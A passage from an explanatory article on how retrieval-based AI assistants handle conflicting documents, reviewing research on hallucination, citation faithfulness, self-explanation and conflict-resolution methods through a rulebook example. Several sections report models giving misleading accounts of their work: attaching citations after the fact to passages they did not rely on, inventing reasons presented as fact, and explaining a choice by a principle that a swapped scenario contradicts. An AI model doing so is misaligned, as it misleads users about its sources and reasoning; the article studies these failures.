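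Hagar and colleagues did not test contradictions directly. Their closest prompt asked how the Supreme Court's ruling on TikTok and a *Washington Post* article about the case were similar or different. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated on this prompt with every number of documents tested, so it accounts for five of their ten flawed responses. This is consistent with the idea that comparing sources encourages unsupported interpretation, but one prompt about one pair of documents is weak evidence.

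The small sample also limits what the overall rates show. If NotebookLM's 15 responses were a random sample, its true rate could be from about 2% to 40%, and its advantage over the other products could be due to chance. Only one person judged the responses, all the documents were about one subject, and the products have changed since mid-2025. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional.

The paper also contradicts itself about how many responses ChatGPT and Gemini gave. Its methods section lists 10 for ChatGPT, which would leave 15 for Gemini, but its results section reports flaws in 4 of 10 Gemini responses and 6 of 15 ChatGPT responses. Both fractions equal 40%, so the error rates are unaffected. The methods section is probably right, because its counts fit the paper's statement that 5 "alarming" hallucinations made up 14% of the total. Flawed responses contained an average of 4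 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. With six flawed responses from Gemini and four from ChatGPT, the total across all three products is 36, and 5 is 14% of that. With those two counts swapped, the total would be 31 and the share 16%.

### Citations attached after the answer

A citation suggests that the answer came from the cited passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that this doesn't follow even if the passage supports the answer. They call a citation of passage a for statement s faithful if

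- a is among the passages the model received,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal influence on s.

Most evaluations check only the second condition. A model that learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer from memory and then look for a passage that matches it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If it finds a passage that gives Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but doesn't show where the answer came from. It may instead cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife because the name appears there. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

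To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 12% if it was on an unrelated subject.

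These figures are hard to interpret without a control, because the model might have cited some of the passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered Heath Ledger when asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

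Adding four words to a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation to it in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set of web texts. Without the added words, the model never cited those passages for that sentence. The control also casts doubt on the earlier 55%. Khan and Bhuyan's model cited 79% to 90% of the altered passages that it had already cited for another sentence, but this is weak evidence that the added words had an effect, because the model had cited all of those passages before they were altered.

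They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

These results apply only to models with 7 billion parameters. They also allow a milder reading, in which the model really did rely on the plot summary the second time because the added words made it look more like a source. Even so, the test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage that doesn't contain the answer. A model could cite a passage for an invented origin in the same way. If it writes that "a later edition raised the loss to two steps", the passage that best matches those words is rule 3.4, which includes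 the loss but has no mention of an edition.

Explaining a contradiction also requires at least two documents, and models seem to make errors much more often when they combine documents than when they summarise one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and pass notes to one another until one of them writes a report. The researchers sampled sentences from each agent's output and checked them against what that agent had received.

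Agents that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the documents found by a search made mistakes in 62.0%. These figures include missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports originated with the agent that wrote the report, and roughly 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements. A model checked the sentences for mistakes, and its verdicts matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences.

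### When the assistant explains its own choice

The player might also ask, "Why did you use rule 3.4?" That question is about the model, so a faithful answer would describe what actually led it to the ruling. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a test with two yes-or-no values:

- I = 1 if adding a piece of information to the prompt changes the model's decision, and 0 if it doesn't.
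- M = 1 if the model's explanation mentions that information, and 0 if it doesn't.

An explanation is faithful on this point if I = M. The correlation between I and M over many questions measures how faithful a model's explanations are in general.

An explanation can fail this test and still be right about the documents. Suppose the prompt contains only rules 9.2 and 3.4, and the model answers "two steps in winter". After the researcher adds rule 1.1, the model gives the same answer but now cites rule 1.1 as the reason. The added rule didn't change the answer (I = 0), but the explanation cites it (M = 1), so the explanation counts as unfaithful even though rule 1.1 does settle which rule prevails. The test could also be wrong about the model, which may have relied on the more specific rule at first and on rule 1.1 once it was available.

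Researchers disagree about how much models can report about their own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a model's explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision being explained.

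Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view, based on whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

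gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it achieves 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

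But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The position paper's argument may still hold, because an explanation can help to predict behaviour without describing the process behind it. The experiment also didn't use conflicting documents. Even a faithful account of why the model chose rule 3.4 would not show why the books differ. If the model chose that rule because of a mistaken assumption that there was a later edition, a faithful explanation would repeat the mistake.

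### Tests that come close

As of October 2026, no published test appears to compare a model's explanation with the known reason two documents differ and count the reasons the model invents, though several tests measure something related.

The closest ability researchers have measured is naming the type of conflict. The best accuracy in the original CONFLICTS experiments was 65.3%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on 406 of the benchmark's questions. The same model scored 61.3%, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, or 66.7% when allowed to reason for longer. Even a correct label is only the start of an explanation, because "outdated information" doesn't identify the later edition or the passage that mentions it.

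*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 11,865 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. Many of the pairs only seem to contradict each other. In the motivating example, one claim, based on samples from Greek intensive care units, is that a certain threshold correctly identifies bacteria that the antibiotic colistin can treat. The other is that the same threshold misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. As well as labelling the pair, the model should use a list of 13 factors, such as geography, bacterial strain and laboratory method, to identify how the studies differ. It should also choose the most important factor and explain in writing how the claims fit together.

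This is close to explaining an origin, but the reference answers are unreliable. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced most of them, and experts did not check the full set. When a model from another family labelled a sample, the two models agreed on 64% of it, only slightly better than chance given the uneven mix of labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.20). The benchmark scores written explanations by how closely their wording and meaning resemble the reference, so an invented reason could score well if it resembled the reference, which could itself contain an invention.

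In *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (2026), a language model proposed a theory to reconcile conflicting studies, and experts who hadn't seen it gave their own interpretations. On average, the experts chose the same broad direction as the model in 8 of 13 cases from management and psychology and 9.7 of 12 from education. The samples are small, and nobody knew the real reason the studies differed, so agreement shows that the model's theory was plausible to experts but not that it was true.

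One test even rewards invention. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, gave 13 models 195 pairs of statements that seem to contradict each other and asked for an explanation that makes them compatible. In their opening example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if her daily chore is to buy coffee for her coworkers. Another model judged whether an explanation met two conditions:

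- Effective: the first statement and the explanation together imply the second statement.
- Coherent: the explanation doesn't contradict the first statement.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 62.6% of its explanations meeting both conditions. Longer answers, counting the reasoning before them, tended to do worse, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each pair.

The two statements about Cassie don't mention coworkers or a chore. The researchers deliberately don't assess whether an explanation has any support, because they see their task as the first stage of an inquiry, in which people collect possible explanations before checking them. That is a sensible way to form hypotheses, but a source-grounded assistant also needs to check them. Suppose the statements are "The series book gives a loss of one step" and "Players remove two steps". The explanation "An official erratum raised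 the loss to two" would probably pass even if no such erratum existed. A high score therefore shows that a model can think of plausible explanations, an ability that is equally useful for helpful guesses and for confabulations.

### A test with planted conflicts

A better test would use conflicts that the researchers created themselves, so they would know the origin of each one. They could write 200 short sets of documents, each containing one conflict, with forty sets for each of five origins: an override, a later edition, a difference in scope, a difference of opinion and a plain error.

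Each set would then have two versions. The first would include a passage that states the origin of the contradiction, such as a precedence clause or a note on what changed in the second edition. The second would replace that passage with one of the same length about something else, and the researchers would remove other clues, such as dates and headings. In the supply example, the second version would keep only two sentences about the loss, one giving one step and the other giving two. Before the test, several people should read the second versions to check that they can't work out the origin from what is left.

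The model would answer the same question about both versions: "Why do these documents differ?" Two people would sort each answer into one of five groups: the stated origin with the right passage, the stated origin without it, a labelled guess, no reason given, or an unsupported reason presented as fact. The main results would be two rates:

correct explanations = answers with the real origin and the passage that shows it ÷ all sets that state the origin

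invented reasons = answers with an unsupported reason presented as fact ÷ all sets that don't state it

Both rates are necessary, because an assistant can do well on either one with a bad strategy:

| Assistant | Correct explanations | Invented reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers that the documents don't show why | 0% | 0% |
| Always blames a later edition | 20% at most | 100% |
| Gives the origin when the documents contain it, and otherwise admits that they don't | 100% | 0% |

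The second assistant would be right by chance on a fifth of the sets that don't state the origin, but those answers should count as inventions because nothing in the documents supports them. With 200 such sets, a measured invention rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, far narrower than the range of 2% to 40% around NotebookLM's result in the newsroom test.

Two additions would show more about the cause of any errors. The researchers could also ask a neutral question, "Do the documents show why they differ?", to find out how many explanations the model invents because "why" assumes the documents contain one. They could change the stated origin, for instance from a later edition to a difference in scope, while leaving the conflict as it is. If the model still attributes the conflict to a later edition, it is giving a default answer, even if it cites the right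 passage.

Researchers should score labelled guesses separately, since some are more useful than others. They could adapt the scale from *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), which tests assistants whose stored memories of a user conflict. An answer gets 0 for no causal explanation, 1 for a tautology, 2 for a generic or weakly supported cause, 3 for an explicit hypothesis tied to specific evidence, and 4 for weighing several causes and arguing for the most likely one. For example, "The rules differ because they give different losses" would score 1.

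The scale can't replace the count of invented reasons, because a confident, well-argued answer that attributes the contradiction to a later edition could earn a 4 even if the documents don't show whether there was a later edition.

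## What makes the answers more reliable?

The first remedy is to prepare the documents before anyone asks a question. If they no longer contain the conflict between rules 9.2 and 3.4, the assistant can't mishandle it.

### Preparing the documents

A player who knows that rule 3.4 overrides rule 9.2 can merge them into one current text:

> 9.2 (merged). At the end of the turn, an unsupplied unit loses one step, or two steps in a winter turn. Sources: series rule 9.2; game rule 3.4, which takes precedence under series rule 1.1.

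A search that finds this passage also finds the exception, so the model no longer has to decide which rule takes priority. The list of sources lets the assistant explain where the two numbers come from.

*Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a construction contract where merging would help. The original 2020 text requires Grade 25 concrete, but after amendments in 2022 and 2024 the right answer is Grade 40. A search for the concrete grade returns all three texts, current or not.

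Merging is sensible advice, but none of the experiments described so far tested it. It takes work, which the player has to repeat when a new edition appears. A mistake in the merged text is also hard to discover, because the assistant will quote it accurately and cite the player's own version. It is safest to keep the original books at hand but outside the notebook.

Labeling documents takes less work. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) gives a sample header for a company procedure that lists the original file, the team that verified the text, the verification date and the date after which the text counts as stale. A label for the game book could be "Second edition, March 2024. For this game only. Takes precedence over the series rules where they differ."

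Ahmed and colleagues found that the models they tested responded far more to an explicit end date than to dates alone. The end date worked about equally well in a sentence and in a small table, though smaller models improved less. "First edition, replaced in March 2024" is therefore a better label than "First edition, 2019". Each section needs its own label, because the search may return a passage without the title page. The experiment was about outdated guidance, so it doesn't show whether labels for scope help with overrides.

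Removing superseded versions is simpler still. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark with 96,124 questions, found that outdated documents made models prone to confident wrong answers. In a company system, moving an old file to an archive may not be enough, because a search can still return old versions if its index includes the version history (*ContextNest*, 2026).

A model can also remove unsuitable documents itself. In a method described in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), the model first lists the documents worth keeping, leaving out any that are irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy. A second call then answers from the listed documents, or from all the documents if the list is empty. This could go wrong when one rule overrides another only in some cases. Rule 9.2 may look superseded by rule 3.4 even though it applies in every turn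 outside winter, so the model should remove only text that no longer applies to any case.

### Fetching the exception along with the rule

If the documents aren't changed, the search has to find the exception. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The report that announced the flaw uses nearly the same words as the question, but the release note for the fix uses different words and ranks only 420th in a collection of about 2,300 documents.

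Bacellar's remedy has two stages. The system first searches as usual and finds the report. It then looks up the report's identifier in an index that links each document to its replacement, and adds the replacement to the results. These are the shares of questions for which the replacement was among the top five results:

| Documents | Questions | Word search | Embedding search | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
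| Security flaws and their fixes | 159 | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| Supreme Court decisions and the rulings that overturned them | 122 | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| Drug approvals and recalls | 500 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

Word search did well on court decisions because a ruling that overturns another usually names it. Two-stage search did only slightly better there, and the difference could be due to chance. On the security questions, larger embedding models were no better than the smallest. Two-stage search also led to better answers. When a fix for a security flaw existed, GPT-4o mini wrongly described the flaw as unpatched in 39% of cases with ordinary embedding search, compared with 16% with two-stage search.

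The method works only if someone has recorded which documents belong together. None of the 159 release notes contained the identifier of the flaw that the release fixed, so the links came from the database's records. Someone would also have to record that rule 3.4 modifies rule 9.2.

Overrides also need a change to the method. If A is the set of passages from the first search, the second stage expands it to

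cl(A) = A ∪ {every text that takes precedence over a text in A}.

Bacellar then keeps only the texts that nothing else outranks, which is right for a recalled drug. Applied to the supply rules, the same step would discard rule 9.2 and leave the model without an answer for ordinary turns. For an override, the model should receive the whole of cl(A) and the precedence clause. Bacellar lists exceptions among several extensions that still need work, so the table doesn't show how well the method handles them.

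In the earlier made-up calculation, the search found all three supply rules only about 29% of the time. Putting rule 1.1 in every prompt adds one sentence and leaves only rules 9.2 and 3.4 to find, which raises the chance of having all three to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If an index also links rules 9.2 and 3.4 in both directions, finding either one is enough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%.

### Searching by version and scope

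Huwiler and colleagues designed VersionRAG for documents that have several versions. During indexing, a model extracts each document's title and version number from its first pages, and the system groups the versions in order. The system also compares neighbouring versions and stores a description of each change. When someone asks a question, a model classifies it as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them, and the system searches accordingly.

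With DeepSeek-R1 70B, VersionRAG answered 90 of the 100 test questions correctly, compared with 58 for standard RAG and 64 for a general graph-based search. It got all 20 questions about a particular version right, and six of the ten about changes that no document recorded. The benefit was smaller with the small Llama 3 8B, where VersionRAG answered 55 questions correctly and standard RAG answered 47. Indexing the 34 documents cost $0.17 and took 25 minutes. The system can fail if the version number appears only in the file name. None of the six categories of test questions covered overrides.

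A search can filter by more than a document's edition. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe DeepKnown, their company's commercial system for Chinese official documents. It records each document's issuer, dates and region, and whom the document applies to. It uses these details to exclude documents that don't fit the question, then ranks the rest. If too little remains, it relaxes one filter at a time. If the evidence is still insufficient, it declines to answer and tells the user what is missing.

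On 200 questions about roughly 73,000 documents, DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Gemini File Search, Google's retrieval service for developers, scored 88.1. Up to 4 points of the difference come from eight questions on which Google's service scored zero because it returned no answer or no citation. The two systems also used different models, so the filters may account for only part of the rest. But seven of Google's answers were wrong but included citations, the kind of error users are least likely to notice. One gave a district's allowance for doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan when the rule sets it at 200,000.

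A strict filter can exclude the right document because of one wrongly recorded date. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in the recorded details is high, and people review those details. This review is worth the effort for a government help desk but not for a player with two rulebooks.

### How ConflictRAG resolves conflicts before answering

Even a good search can return passages that differ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, add a stage between the search and the answer:

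1. The system retrieves five documents, which make ten pairs.
2. An embedding model turns each document, joined to the question, into a vector. A small neural network compares the two vectors in each pair and estimates whether the documents conflict, and whether the conflict is factual, temporal or a matter of opinion.
3. If the network's confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o mini judges the pair instead. This happens for 27% of pairs.
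4. The system resolves each conflict according to its type. It chooses the most credible source for a factual conflict and the latest one for a temporal conflict. For a difference of opinion, it keeps every view and attributes each to its source.
5. GPT-4o mini writes the answer, with notes on the conflict, the sources and its confidence.

To choose the most credible source, a model scores each one from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. A criterion counts for more when it separates the sources clearly. If pᵢⱼ is source i's share of all the points given for criterion j, and there are m sources, then

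Eⱼ = −(1 ÷ ln m) × Σᵢ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ,

and the weight of the criterion is proportional to 1 − Eⱼ. If every source has the same authority score, for example, E is 1 and authority has no weight. The system then prefers the source closest to an imaginary one with the best score on every criterion. It agreed with people's choice in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a model chose directly.

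The researchers compared ConflictRAG with six other methods. The best of these was a single prompt that told the model to identify the conflicts, classify them and resolve them step by step. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Standard RAG | Single prompt | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

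ConflictRAG scores 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than the single prompt, but some of this lead may come from its format, because GPT-4o graded the answers and may have given higher scores to those with notes. Without the notes, the lead is 3.1 to 3.7 points. The single prompt alone achieved about two-thirds or more of the total improvement over standard RAG, so people who can change only their prompt may still get much of the benefit.

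Removing conflict detection reduced accuracy on NQ-Conflict the most, by 16.6 points. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points without conflict resolution and by 7.9 points when the system treated every conflict as factual. Using the small network instead of having GPT-4o mini judge every pair cuts the cost by 62%, but lowers detection accuracy from 95.1% to 90.8%.

None of the three benchmarks specifically tests overrides, and the system has no category for them. If it classified the supply rules as a factual conflict, it would choose between the two books by credibility. Both come from the same publisher, so authority would probably matter little, and the choice could depend on which book is newer or more specific. If it classified the conflict as temporal, it would follow the newer book. Neither procedure uses rule 1.1, and both favour one rule when the full answer needs two.

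### Conflicts between a document and the model's memory

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, address a different problem, in which a retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training. Their method, TCR, gives the model three numbers along with the prompt:

- Relevance: how closely the text matches the question's subject.
- Factual consistency: how well the two agree on the facts.
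- Self-answerability: how likely the model is to know the answer without the text.

Two embedding models calculate the first two numbers, relevance and consistency. Both are trained on facts, each accompanied by a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. The relevance model learns to place the contradiction near the original fact because both have the same subject, while the consistency model learns to keep them apart because they can't both be true. High relevance with low consistency therefore indicates a conflict.

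A small network converts the three numbers into a vector and places it before the prompt, along with 20 other vectors trained for this purpose. The model stays unchanged. The additions amount to 0.3% of its parameters and slow it by about 6%.

TCR detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 79.1% for the next best method and 71.2% for prompting alone. On ordinary questions with one web page as the source, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B to 54.8%, about 4 points above the best alternative.

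The main claim about misleading documents is less convincing. According to the abstract, TCR reduced the rate at which these documents overrode the model's correct knowledge by 29.3 points. But in the results table, where lower rates are marked as better, the rate rises in all six comparisons with plain prompting, in one case from 19.5% to 61.9%. The table may be mislabeled, since the researchers elsewhere treat a fall in this measure as a loss. Even if it is, the differences range from 36.6 to 43.0 points, so none matches the 29.3 points in the abstract.

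TCR would also be a doubtful choice for a rulebook. Ye and colleagues found that when a model had high self-answerability, it replaced its remembered answer with the document's only 4% of the time, and they suggest trusting the model's memory in such cases. A player wants the model to follow the document instead, because it may confidently remember a rule from the first edition. The main experiments contrast a document with the model's memory, so they show little about conflicts between two documents and don't test overrides. Like the activation steering tested on CONTEXTCONFLICT, TCR also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial products don't have.

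### Letting each document have its own advocate

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each document to a separate copy of the model. In their example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One copy reads about the basketball player and answers 1963, another reads about a professor of the same name and answers 1956, and a third reads a document with a false date, 1998. Another copy, the aggregator, compares their answers and writes a summary. The other copies read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

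This method, MADAM-RAG, prevents a view that appears in only one document from disappearing among several that disagree with it. Wang, Prasad and colleagues compared it with a standard prompt containing all the documents. Answers counted as correct only if they included every right answer and no wrong one:

| Model | Misinformation (FaithEval) | Shared names (AmbigDocs) | Both, plus irrelevant text (RAMDocs) |
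|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The gains are large when the documents have one kind of problem but small when they have several, as real collections often do. The method also requires much more computation. RAMDocs has about 5.5 documents per question, so three full rounds take roughly 20 calls to the model instead of one, although the debate ends early if no copy changes its answer.

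The test included no cases where one document overrides another. With the supply rules, the model copy that reads the series book would answer "one step", and the copy that reads the game book would answer "two in winter". The aggregator could combine these answers correctly only if one of the copies passed on rule 1.1. That rule is in the series book, but the copy that reads it might leave it out as irrelevant.

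### A prompt for the supply question

Most users can change neither the search nor the model, but they can write better instructions. Here is a prompt for the two rulebooks:

> Answer only from the rulebooks supplied. Where the game's rules differ from the series rules, follow the game's rules for the cases they cover and the series rules for all others. If two rules give different answers, quote the relevant sentence from each, with its book and rule number, and tell me which applies when. If the rulebooks don't settle the question, give each possible reading. If a passage says why the rules differ, give that reason. Otherwise write "The documents give no reason." If the rules don't conflict, just answer the question.

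For the question "How many steps does an unsupplied unit lose?", it should produce an answer like this:

> An unsupplied unit loses one step, or two in a winter turn. Series rule 9.2 reads, "An unsupplied unit loses one step at the end of the turn." Game rule 3.4 reads, "In winter turns an unsupplied unit loses two steps." Rule 3.4 takes precedence in winter under series rule 1.1. The documents give no reason for the higher loss.

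Nobody has tested this prompt, but there is some evidence for parts of it. Stating the order of precedence means the system doesn't have to retrieve rule 1.1. It also tells the model what kind of conflict to expect. In CONFLICTS, this improved answers considerably when the stated kind was correct. The limit to "the cases they cover" should keep the model from discarding rule 9.2 in summer.

Requiring a model to quote each side of a conflict makes it harder to leave one rule out. The model can still quote both rules correctly and apply the wrong one, so the quotations mainly help the reader check the answer. Telling the model that it need not give a reason should discourage invented explanations, but this is inferred from experiments on abstention, where telling models they could abstain helped but did not solve the problem.

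The first instruction makes an outdated text more likely to mislead the model, as a similar instruction did in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, so the player should check that the notebook contains the right editions. The instruction about precedence also has to match the series. It would produce wrong rulings for a Compass Games series in which the newer series rules prevail.

Extra instructions can also make answers less reliable, as they did with the nested spacecraft rules. Before relying on a prompt, a player could test it on a few questions with known answers, including one where an exception applies, one where it doesn't, and one with no conflict.

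### What the user can check

After receiving an answer, a player can make three checks without special tools:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open both cited passages | A lost heading, an old edition or an invented reason | A rule that the answer doesn't cite |
| Ask about each source separately | A difference that the combined answer left out | Which source takes precedence |
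| Reverse the order of the sources | An answer that depends on their position | An error that occurs in both orders |

When opening a passage, the player should read up to the nearest heading and check which edition the passage comes from. This can be awkward with a one-page erratum because, according to Google's FAQ, the assistant cites a very short source as a whole instead of pointing to a passage in it.

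The player can ask about each source separately by selecting only the series book, asking the question, and then asking it again with only the game book selected. If the answers differ, the player can look for a clause saying which book takes precedence. Asking separately resembles the first round of MADAM-RAG, whose results suggest that separate answers aren't enough. Without an aggregator, its accuracy on FaithEval rose by 21.1 points between one round and three, so much of the benefit came from comparing the answers. The check also triples the number of questions, and free accounts were limited to 50 a day when Google wrote the list.

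Reversing the order is easiest in an ordinary chat, where the player can paste in the game rules and then the series rules, and start again with the order switched. In a notebook, the system may arrange the passages itself. All three checks are sensible, but the support for them is indirect. Researchers have shuffled passages to measure position bias, though none of the studies described here measured how many errors users catch with any of the three checks.

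### When warnings do more harm than good

All these measures make an assistant more alert to conflicts, so it may also report some that aren't there. Together, ConflictRAG's published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flags about 5% of the document pairs that agree. It checks ten pairs for each question. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a question without conflicts is

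1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Suppose 10 of a player's 100 questions involve a real conflict and the system detects 9 of them. It would also raise false alarms on about 36 of the other 90, so only one warning in five would be real. The true number of false alarms is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on the same documents. Even so, a player who keeps finding nothing wrong will soon stop reading the warnings. The same problem affects searches for every contradiction in a collection, which produce even longer lists of false alarms.

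Whether such a system is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that a warning is real, M the cost of missing a real conflict and F the cost of checking a false one, warnings are worth having when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If the chance of a real conflict is one in five, a warning is worthwhile only when missing the conflict would do more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That is clearly true for a drug dose, but less clearly for a board game, where checking a rule interrupts play.

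Detecting a conflict where none exists can also make a correct answer worse. Suppose one rule gives the loss for land units and another for ships. If ConflictRAG mistook this difference in scope for a factual conflict, it would choose the more credible source and might leave out the other rule. The researchers report 76.6% accuracy on questions without conflicts but no figure for standard RAG on the same questions, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

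An assistant can avoid many unnecessary warnings by putting the condition in the answer. For example, "One step, or two in a winter turn" gives the player all the information that a warning about rules 9.2 and 3.4 would. An explicit warning is more useful when the documents don't settle the question, such as when neither book defines "turn".
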